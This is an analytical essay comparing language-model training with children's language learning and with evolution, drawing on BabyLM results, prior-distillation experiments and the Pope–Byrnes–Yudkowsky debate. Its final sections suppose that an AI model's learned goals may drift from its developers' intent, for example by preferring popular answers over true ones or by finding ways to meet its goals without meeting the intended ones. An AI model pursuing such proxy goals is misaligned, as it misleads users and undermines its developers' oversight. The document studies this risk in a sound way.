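Children and language models may learn the same things in a different order. English-speaking children start using "a" before "the", while BabyLM models learn "the" first.

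### What made the small models better

All the standard 2025 entries had the same word limits, so differences between them show how much the training method matters. The table gives average scores on the language tasks. GPT-2 is an ordinary next-token model with a design OpenAI published in 2019.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
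| Winning new entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so the better method needed at most a tenth as much text to match GPT-2. This result comes from small models and one set of tests, and might not hold for a model the size of K2.

GPT-BERT has a different architecture from GPT-2 and is trained on two tasks. It predicts the next token, as GPT-2 does, and also fills in tokens hidden in the middle of a passage, using the words on both sides. One plausible reason this helps is that hiding different words each time turns the same sentence into a new exercise. The winner with 10 million words built on this by hiding the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict.

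The same approach seems to work in another language. A separate contest for Chinese drew final submissions from 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the winners of all three tracks were encoder-only models, a type that reads the words on both sides of a gap. (The BabyLM Challenge itself has added a track for 2026 that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, as Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in their call for papers.)

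Smaller changes also helped. One team in 2025 got better grammar scores from smaller batches. Another split words into meaningful parts, such as "un-" and "-ed", instead of the usual tokens. That improved results by about 20 percent on EWoK and about 40 percent on a test of tracking objects as someone moves them between boxes. Ordering the text from easy to hard, which many teams tried because it seems natural for a child, has mostly helped little. Choosing training examples based on the model's own uncertainty worked better.

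None of these methods gives the network knowledge of English in advance. The architecture is a prior in the broad sense, and under Byrnes's division the researchers' trial and error would correspond to evolution. But the results show that it is possible to train with much less data without the long training on earlier text that, according to the argument from size, must replace the child's inheritance.

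More computation can also make up for missing text. In 2024, models that went through their text more times did better. For 2025, the organizers limited models to ten passes in the text-only tracks, partly because a child does not hear the same sentences hundreds of times and partly so that teams with more chips would not have an advantage. Under the limit, the total number of operations no longer had much to do with the scores in those tracks.

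The BabyLM comparison gives models about as many words as a child hears, but far less computation. The larger GPT-BERT model had about 120 million weights and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting every pass, which comes to about 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula. By the age of 12, a child's brain has performed about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate of its speed, or roughly 350,000 times as many. Even at the lowest speed in his main range, the brain performs more than 3,000 times as many. Nobody has trained a network on a child's number of words with anything close to a child's computation, so some of the gap that seems to come from models lacking a child's prior could come from their using less computation.

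### Recordings of individual children

BabyLM text mixes many sources, so training on it does not show what a network could learn from the speech one child hears. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on the transcripts from each of their 20 families. They also trained models on mixtures of families and on all the transcripts together. They used GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, in two sizes each, and repeated every run five times because results from so little text vary by chance.

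The larger version of GPT-2 scored 55 percent on Zorro when trained on the average family's transcripts, which came to 142,000 tokens. It scored 58 percent with the transcripts of the family with the most recorded speech, about 725,000 tokens, and 67 percent with all 2.8 million tokens together. Scores on EWoK and COMPS stayed at 50 percent throughout, no better than guessing. COMPS checks whether a model infers that a made-up kind of animal has the properties of animals in general.

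The full set of transcripts contains only about as much speech as an average child hears in four months, so low scores are not surprising. Including more families did not raise scores when the total amount of speech stayed the same. Training on 734,000 tokens from all 20 families gave a score of 57 percent, about the same as training on the largest set from a single family. Some families' speech was much better training material than others', and the amount of speech explained only part of the difference. Feng and colleagues examined 175 features of the transcripts and found that the best predictors combined the variety of words and sentences with the way adults and children took turns. This broadly agrees with what psychologists have found to help children.

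They also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple child-adult conversations written by GPT-4. Scores on meaning and world knowledge rose faster with this artificial text than with the real transcripts. People talking in a kitchen don't need to describe what everyone can see, while GPT-4's dialogues have to put the whole scene into words. A child gets the missing information by looking, so the result doesn't show that real speech is poor data for children. GPT-4 was also trained on an enormous amount of text, so its dialogues may pass on some of what it learned.

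### Children's word learning speeds up

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured how the number of times children need to hear a word before saying it falls with age, and looked for the same change in language models. The data on children came from checklists on which parents marked the words their child could say. They covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, each with at least three checklists from different ages.

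Frank's formula for the odds that a child says a particular word is, in simplified form,

odds = constant × age^κ

The constant depends on the child and on how hard the word is. Children hear speech at a roughly steady rate, so their age is used to measure how much they have heard. Every hour of speech counts the same if κ (kappa) is 1, and later hours count for more if κ is greater than 1.

In the five datasets, average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 5 percent chance of saying a particular word at 18 months. With κ at 10.6, the odds rise 21-fold by 24 months, and the chance becomes about 53 percent. If κ were 1, the odds would rise by only a third, bringing the chance to about 7 percent.

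Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly the models' predictions of each word improved with more data, on a scale that matches κ. The values clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across models trained on larger and larger samples. The models kept improving, but they learned no more from a word late in the data than from one near the beginning.

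This is a real difference between children and models, although the measurements are not identical. The children's figures come from what they said, which also depends on how well they could pronounce words, while the models did not have to speak. Frank also notes that his evidence comes from fitting a formula, not from an experiment that changed how fast children learn. Some abilities in models also grow unevenly. In the 2025 BabyLM round, models showed no progress on the past tense of made-up verbs for the first 10 to 50 million words of training, and then began to improve.

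Frank offers two explanations for the children's acceleration. Their memory and processing speed mature, so they get more out of each sentence. They also use what they already know to learn more, for example by working out a new word from the familiar words around it. These explanations have different implications for the argument from size. Maturation follows a programme that evolution produced, so it would be part of the child's inheritance, though as a growing ability to learn rather than knowledge present at birth. A child learns through experience to use known words to work out new ones, and in principle a model could too.

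### Networks with a built-in prior

If models need more data than children because they lack a good prior, giving a network one should reduce the data it needs. McCoy and Griffiths tested this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025).

The researchers started from a program that assigns a probability to every possible rule before it receives any data. Each rule defines a formal language, which is a set of strings, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program favours simple rules by giving higher probabilities to languages with short definitions. An earlier study had shown that a program of this kind can often work out the rule from ten strings or fewer.

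To transfer this preference to a network, McCoy and Griffiths used a method called meta-learning:

1. They drew a language at random, with simple languages more likely to come up.
2. They made a copy of the network and trained the copy on a few strings from that language.
3. They tested the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would do better after the same training.

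After up to 25,000 rounds, the network had starting weights that let it learn a new language quickly. The researchers then tested it on 56 languages it had not seen. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the original program to reach the same score. The network with the prior needed nearly as few as the program, although it had the same architecture as the ordinary network and learned each language in the same way.

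In a harder test, McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words of English that parents had said to their children. They measured the networks' predictions by perplexity, where a value of 20 means that the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. The ordinary network reached 19.75 and the one with the prior reached 19.67. With half the text, the figures were 23.4 and 22.7.

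Doubling the text from half to the full amount lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. At that rate, the prior's improvement was roughly equivalent to adding 13 percent more text when training on half the data, and 2 percent more when training on all of it. The benefit was larger for some small networks trained on very little text. With 1/32 of the data, the prior reduced perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

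The tenfold saving on artificial languages thus shrank to a few percent on English, as one would expect if a prior's value depends on how well it fits the task. The formal languages had at most ten symbols each, whereas the English text had more than 17,000 different words. The prior was more useful where English resembled the formal languages. For example, the network with the prior usually coped better with long chains of similar phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which follow the same pattern as ABABAB. A prior that suited English better might save far more text, but the experiment cannot show how much.

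Two later papers question what the network gained. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that it gained a good starting point rather than a prior, meaning a preference that keeps influencing the learner as data arrives. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it memorized its examples and got worse at predicting new ones, which a learner with a lasting preference for simple rules should not do.

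The researchers also gave the network examples from a language in which each string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which covers only the 25 most common strings. But when the researchers tested it on strings with up to 1,000 As, it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 As. The original program learned the rule exactly from the same number of examples. Networks of this type can count this way, so the limit came from how this one learned.

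Goodale et al. (2025) found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-learning on one formal language can help as much as meta-learning on 5,000, if that language requires something useful such as counting. They conclude that the network learns reusable mechanisms rather than a set of probabilities for different languages.

Both criticisms concern the strict sense of "prior". In the broader sense, anything a learner brings to its data, good starting weights and a ready-made counter are both priors. Evolution could have helped children by giving them either of these or a better learning rule. Well and colleagues' results suggest that good starting weights alone give only limited protection against memorization, because further training can turn a network that generalizes well into one that memorizes.

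Other attempts to give networks a head start have had mixed results. In the 2025 BabyLM round, one team trained a model on artificial formal languages, then adapted it to English by training only a small number of weights. It beat a model in which all the weights could change on tests of grammar and word forms. In 2024, however, entries with built-in linguistic assumptions tended to score lower than other kinds of entry, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. Those low scores are better evidence about the researchers' assumptions than about the ones evolution gave children, because nobody knows exactly what children's built-in assumptions are.

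Some linguists also think that the successes of models without such assumptions prove less than they seem to. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on McCoy and Griffiths, argues that earlier attempts to teach models the core of a language without a language-specific prior used much more data and easier tasks.

### How much each explanation can account for

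K2's training text contains about 116,000 times as much language as a child hears. The experiments do not show exactly how much each cause contributes to this gap, though some contributions are easier to estimate than others.

The developer's choice to use more text and a smaller model accounts for a factor of about five, if the scaling formula is right. In the BabyLM results, better training methods reduced the data needed by another factor of ten. If these savings were independent and also applied to large models, they would together account for a factor of 50, leaving a factor of more than 2,000 unexplained. Both conditions are doubtful, so this calculation is only illustrative.

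Much of the remainder probably comes from the many subjects that a model is expected to know and a child is not. Many of the relevant facts appear in only a few documents. Even a perfect learner would have to read about an obscure court case to know its details, and a collection large enough to include thousands of such details must contain a great deal of other text. A better prior would not remove this need. Children do not inherit knowledge of court cases either, so the text that supplies it does not replace anything evolution gave them. Researchers have not measured what share of K2's text falls into this category.

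Poorer data is a reasonable explanation for the failures on world knowledge, because a network trained only on text is given sentences like "she dropped the cup" without any images of things falling. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* trained a separate network on head-camera video and speech from each of three children, then tested whether the networks could pick which of four images matched a word. The results gave robust evidence that a fairly general learning method can connect words with what a child sees. Matching words to images is much less than understanding a whole language, but the networks had no built-in knowledge of words.

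However, adding pictures has not yet made models better at language itself. One BabyLM track provides 100 million words, half of them with images. The better of its two standard models scored 55.8 on the 2025 language tasks, almost the same as GPT-2 trained on 100 million words of text alone. No entry beat the standard models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than they did. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, and the organizers think the ready-made image descriptions they supplied may have limited the models. These results are therefore only weak evidence against the importance of the senses.

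The evidence on interaction is similar. A new track in 2025 let a model produce text and get feedback from a larger one. The winning model wrote stories, and a Llama model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. Fewer than a million tokens of this practice brought gains comparable to those of a model trained on 100 million tokens, mainly in the coherence of its stories and in keeping track of objects. But its average on the language tasks was only 54.4, slightly below GPT-2's. The Llama model had also learned from trillions of tokens, so its grades may have given the winner indirect access to far more language than a child hears. A parent has also heard more language than a child, but far less than the Llama model was trained on.

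The missing prior is still a plausible part of the answer. Children outperform small networks on conversation and knowledge of the world, and Frank's results suggest that children become better learners in ways that networks do not. But no experiment that trains a network on a realistic amount of English has yet found a prior that reduces the text it needs by more than a small fraction. The strongest result, the factor of ten, comes from languages built from only a few letters.

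If pretraining does replace something that evolution gave people, the most likely candidate is in-context learning, because it lets a model pick up a new word or task from a few examples. BabyLM models cannot yet do this reliably. The organizers hoped to test them by giving instructions in the input, but found that models trained on so little text could not learn well enough that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Olsson and others that induction heads appear only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads are small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again.

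That is about 19 to 38 childhoods' worth of words, so in this case a network needs more than one lifetime of text to develop a basic mechanism for learning quickly. But it is at most 0.03 percent of K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens. Induction heads are only the simplest part of in-context learning, and the more advanced parts may take much more text.

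## Why size may not decide which analogy applies

Even if most of K2's extra text replaced something children inherit, pretraining might not resemble evolution in other ways, such as how it forms goals. Pope and Byrnes argue that the structure of each process matters more than its size. Yudkowsky doubts that totals for such different processes can be compared at all.

### The result depends on the unit

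How K2 compares with a human lifetime and with evolution depends on the unit. Its training text contains as many words as 116,000 childhoods, but its training operations equal only about three lifetimes, and its optimization steps equal about 32 hours of brain updates at Pope's rate. These figures don't show which unit matters.

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that if it were generally valid to compare how much of a resource two processes use, energy should work as well as computation. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

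Measured in operations, K2's training is right next to a human lifetime, but measured in energy it is almost halfway, in orders of magnitude, between a lifetime and a single line of human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees. A brain uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 32 years. If Moonshot had trained K2 on H100 chips that drew 700 watts each and ran at 40 percent of capacity, the chips would have used about 5 × 10¹² joules, or 260 lifetimes' worth. The brains in that line of ancestors used about 4 × 10¹⁵ joules, roughly 800 times as much as K2.

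The right unit may depend on the question. Someone licensing books for a training run should count tokens, and someone planning its power supply should count joules. Cotra had good reason to count operations in her forecast, because she wanted to know when developers could afford to train a transformative model, and operations cost money.

Asking whether training is "more like" evolution does not specify a unit of comparison. A person who places K2 near evolution because of the number of words it was trained on has to explain why words rather than operations determine the trait they want to predict. The only convincing explanation would describe how more words produce that trait, and that description would be better evidence than the word count.

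### One rule for every size

Gradient descent uses the same update formula however long a run lasts, although developers adjust the step size to suit the run's length. Doubling 100 million words 17 times gives slightly more text than K2 used, and it is hard to say at which doubling a run would stop resembling a lifetime and start resembling evolution. K2 had processed 100 million words after two of its 231,000 steps, too early to have learned much.

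Some results also change smoothly with size. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* quotes OpenAI's report that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer operations. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, those smaller models took at most 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the central estimate of the brain's speed, that is 2 percent of the computation in a human lifetime, while GPT-4 took about 20 lifetimes' worth. The aspects that OpenAI predicted therefore don't seem to have changed abruptly when training runs passed one lifetime of computation.

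However, a vague boundary can still separate different things. Children differ from adults, even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult. More text can also change what a network learns while the learning rule stays the same. For example, small circuits called induction heads appear only after 19 to 38 childhoods' worth of words, so a model trained on one childhood's worth would lack them.

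What a network has already learned can also change the effect of each new example. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which researchers trained a network to tell whether points on a plane lay inside a circle. Before training, nothing in particular would make a correction for one point follow the shape of a circle. After training, small changes to the weights mostly changed the radius of the network's circle instead of making an exception around one point. A single new example near the edge could therefore correct the network's answers around the whole edge. The update rule had not changed, but the network now generalized from each example in a way that suited the task.

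Size can therefore matter a great deal under a fixed rule. But where these changes happen depends on the network and its data. There is no reason to expect them where a childhood ends or evolution begins, and thirty childhoods' worth of words does not correspond to anything in biology.

### Learners that start afresh

Pope's main objection is that evolution works on two levels, selection and learning within a lifetime, while training works on only one. For every step of selection, each brain makes over a billion updates, and nearly all of that learning is lost when the person dies. In a training run, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the learning accumulates in one network.

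Pope uses the two levels to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Culture let people pass on some of the learning that had previously been lost. He assumes that only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns becomes part of culture. That is still about 120,000 updates' worth of learning for every generation of selection, so he estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

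The estimate assumes that one brain update contributes about as much as one generation of selection, which is far from certain. If each update stored 5 bits, culture would keep 600,000 bits per person per generation. This is about 2 million times the gain from selection at Kimura's typical rate, 1,000 times the gain at the 600-bit limit, and only about eight times the gain at MacKay's limit for sexual reproduction. Pope's explanation depends on a large gap, and most of these figures show one, but its size is very uncertain.

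According to Pope, AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. One well-known two-level training method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation. Pope also doubted that all of OpenAI's experiments for GPT-4 had used as many operations as the final run. He may have underestimated them, since more recent spending figures suggest that experiments can use perhaps ten times as much computation as final runs. But a factor of ten is still eight orders of magnitude short of the billions that he attributes to evolution.

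Reinforcement learning has since made training look slightly more like a process with two levels. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and work something out while it attempts a problem, then start the next attempt without that text. Unlike selection, gradient descent makes the successful reasoning itself more probable, so some of what the model worked out can remain in the weights.

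Pope also thinks gradient descent gives developers more control than natural selection would. It is a white-box method, meaning it uses a system's internal workings to decide how to change the system, while selection acts only on the results. He believes developers have this advantage even if they do not understand the network.

### What genes and weights specify

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by asking what each process designs. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* divides the analogy into three parts: an outer process searches for an inner one, the outer process does most of the design work, and the inner process is intelligent without further help. Byrnes expects at least one of these to be missing when people develop AI as capable as a person. He prefers to compare the genome to the program code that sets up training, within-lifetime learning to the training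 run, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained model.

The genome mostly describes how to build a learner, while the weights contain what a learner has learned. Under this comparison, the weights should not be matched with the genome just because the amount of information they can hold is closer to the genome's than to the brain's.

Byrnes also explains why engineers write learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works best for programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated for people to design, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a large computer. Testing 1,000 of them in runs the size of K2's would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times as many as the largest known training run. The size of these runs makes an evolution-like search impractical, which helps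 explain why people write the algorithms instead.

The match between genome and training code is imperfect. In the AXRP interview, Pope described an experiment where researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitated severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope attributes this to a simple mechanism in the genome that connects a need for salt with whatever the animal has learned about where salt is. Genes can therefore supply specific drives as well as a way to learn, and K2's random starting weights contained nothing similar.

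Weights are also hard to place in the comparison. Byrnes acknowledges that a trained GPT-3 "sorta" learns, because its earlier layers pick up information that its later layers use. An automated search found that ability, much as evolution found the brain's ability to learn. He doubts that this in-context learning is enough for human-level AI, because a person can reconcile two conflicting ideas and keep building on the result, whereas GPT-3's weights stop changing when training ends. If in-context learning became good enough to build on ideas in this way, his reason for rejecting the evolution analogy would be weaker, regardless of how much text the model was trained on.

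### Replies to Pope

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) because Pope's essay had won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Pope had argued that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress if we understand what caused the human jump in abilities and that cause does not apply to AI. Mowshowitz thinks this standard would exclude most historical comparisons, since people can nearly always find some difference in mechanism.

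Two of Mowshowitz's points concern amounts. Pope had written that a developer who wanted to reproduce the human jump by the same mechanism would have to give the inner learner billions of times as much optimization power as the outer process. Mowshowitz asks why the ratio has to be billions, when an inner process might only need to be better than the outer one at the tasks that matter. He also argues that natural selection still acts on culture, but kept it in line with reproduction better when culture changed slowly. Cultures that discouraged having children, such as monastic ones, used to stay small. Both points concern the ratio between two processes rather than how many words a model reads, so they would apply equally to a small model that contained a fast inner learner.

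The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years to develop, abilities grew steadily, and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He thinks such a history should change our expectations about AI, so the actual history should too.

Pope replied in a comment that this depends on how likely the human jump was. Suppose someone is 20 percent confident that learning processes in general tend to produce sudden jumps. If the human jump was 99 percent likely given that tendency and 1 percent likely without it, learning of the jump should raise their confidence to 96 percent. If the jump was 95 percent likely even without that tendency, because of how evolution happened to work, their confidence should rise only to 21 percent. Pope believes the jump was almost inevitable once culture could pass on learning. His conclusion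 follows if he is right, but his claim about culture is harder to establish than the arithmetic.

Animals could pass on more than genes long before humans existed. Many young animals learn by imitating their parents, and beavers leave dams that later generations can use. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If passing on learning was so valuable, why evolution made so little use of these existing channels is a puzzle. On a rival account, culture began to grow rapidly when ideas spread between brains faster than people forgot them. Ideas could then compete and improve much as genes do, but far more quickly. On that account, the human jump was the start of a second evolutionary process, not simply the repair of waste in the first.

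In Pope's account, the important factor is how much learning the process had been discarding, and AI developers discard comparatively little. In the rival account, a modest change could have large effects if it allowed useful ideas to spread and accumulate among AI systems. Neither account gives a reason to think that training a model on more text makes the process more like evolution.

### Computation used in different ways

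Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if everyone agreed to count operations. He thinks evolution, brains and training runs use computation so differently that their totals have almost no bearing on each other. He argues this in a series of imagined conversations with forecasters.

Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. He had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010. They did so in 2008, according to Yudkowsky, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the computation needed depends on how much people know about building minds, which cannot be inferred from the brain's speed.

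Yudkowsky gives a technical reason why the totals might not match. A computer that performs 1,000 operations per second in sequence can imitate one that performs 1,000 operations at once each second, but the reverse is often impossible, because later operations may need the results of earlier ones. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about 100 sequential steps during a quick act of perception. A chip can perform around a billion sequential steps a second. Some tasks may therefore require an enormous number of operations in a brain and far fewer on a chip. He is confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs.

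Yudkowsky considers evolution's total even less informative, because it is the amount of computation needed to produce a mind without any understanding of how minds work. Engineers understand at least a little, and their knowledge grows, so he thinks anyone could have predicted that the total would overestimate what AI needs, rather than being equally likely to be too high or too low.

Cotra's method accounts for growing knowledge by treating better algorithms as a multiplier on computation. Yudkowsky doubts that progress works like this. If methods became only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, someone using 2006 methods should have been able to reproduce any 2021 AI system with 50 times as much computation. He finds that implausible because deep learning had barely begun in 2006. He expected researchers to reach human-level AI through methods that use computation differently.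 He mentioned mixture-of-experts models, a design that K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both use, as an example of what such a change might look like, though he did not expect that particular idea to succeed.

The best reply comes from the recent record. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review argues that no new approach had yet made the old measurements useless, and that better algorithms did act much like a multiplier. It identifies one relevant change of pace, around 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering and the length of the tasks they could complete started to grow faster. It does not consider this the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. It also credits him with expecting human-level AI sooner than Cotra's median date.

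This record supports comparing one trained model with another, since they use similar methods, but it gives much less support for comparing a model with a brain. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to the inference that training resembles a lifetime because K2's training used three lifetimes' worth of operations. It applies equally to the inference that training resembles evolution because the total is larger.

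Evolution's total computation can still serve as a rough upper limit, because this does not require an operation in a worm to be equivalent to one in a chip.

### Checking one inference at a time

Pope's test suggests a more careful way to use either analogy:

1. Name the property to be predicted in the AI system.
2. Name the mechanism that produced it in the biological case.
3. Check whether that mechanism depends on quantity and, if it does, in which unit.

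If the mechanism does not depend on quantity, the next step is to check whether training contains it. When nobody knows the mechanism, as may be true of the human jump in abilities, Mowshowitz's argument has some force. The biological case can then still be weak evidence, but counting tokens does not strengthen that evidence.

Genomes and people both lose most of the detail of experience, but for different reasons. Nothing writes an animal's memories into its DNA, so even a genome a thousand times as large would not preserve them. A brain does record experience, but its capacity limits how much it can keep. A neural network is more like a brain in this respect, since it can memorize passages of its training text word for word, but only as many as its capacity allows.

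The mechanism therefore depends on quantity, measured as the information in the text divided by the capacity of the network. If a network can store 3.6 bits per weight and has to memorize 2.8 bits per token, one with 100 million weights would be full after about 130 million tokens, or about one childhood's worth of words. It would probably fill up sooner, because a small network predicts text less well and so has more to memorize in each token. K2 would be full after about 1.3 trillion tokens, or nearly 10,000 childhoods' worth. K2 was trained on about 12 times as much text as it can hold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 16 times as much.

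Size clearly matters here, but the amount of text has to be compared with the network's capacity. If the small network read 100 childhoods' worth of words, it would be much further beyond its capacity than K2, despite having read less than a thousandth as much. Repetition also matters, since a network can memorize a passage that appears in thousands of documents even when it can't hold most other passages. None of these calculations requires deciding whether training is more like a lifetime or evolution.

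The procedure is harder to apply to the question of whether an AI system's goals will depart from its training target. The biological property here is that people pursue many things besides spreading their genes, and it has at least two proposed mechanisms.

Pope's argument again rests on the two levels, genes and the brain's own learning, and not on the number of tokens. Genes set up simple rewards, such as a liking for sweetness, and each brain learns what to value from its own experience. A person born today is a new learner in a new environment, not an ancient human who has moved to one. The AI equivalent would be two networks trained separately on different data, which we would expect to behave differently. If this is the mechanism, human behaviour is weak evidence about whether one trained network will keep its goals when it meets unfamiliar inputs.

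Mowshowitz accepts that this could explain the difference between ancient and modern people, but does not find it reassuring. The explanation implies that the goals depend heavily on the details of the learner and its data, and developers keep changing both as they build more capable systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares's concern fits another mechanism. Selection favoured desires that usually led to more children in our ancestors' circumstances. The same could happen in a single network if something else usually accompanies the target in its training data, in which case whether quantity matters depends on the data.

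Suppose a developer wants a model to give true answers, and the true answer is nearly always also the popular one. If the two differ in one training task in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of including no such case. Nothing in a run without one would favour a preference for truth over a preference for popularity. A run of a million tasks would include about 100 such cases. But if the true and popular answers never differed in training, even a billion tasks would not favour one preference over the other.

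More training could also make an AI system depart further from what its developers intended. People needed technology to separate sex reliably from having children, and a more capable system might similarly find more ways to achieve its learned goals without achieving the intended ones. The biological comparison does not show whether more training would reduce or increase the problem overall.

In the AXRP interview, Pope gave some evidence that values do not depend much on the amount of data. Blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, although by LeCun's method they take in far fewer bytes. But blind and sighted people have similar genes, grow up in the same families and hear the same language, so this is evidence about one kind of learner in similar surroundings. Researchers could test this more directly by training copies of one network on different numbers of tasks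 like those in the example, then asking them questions whose popular answer is false.
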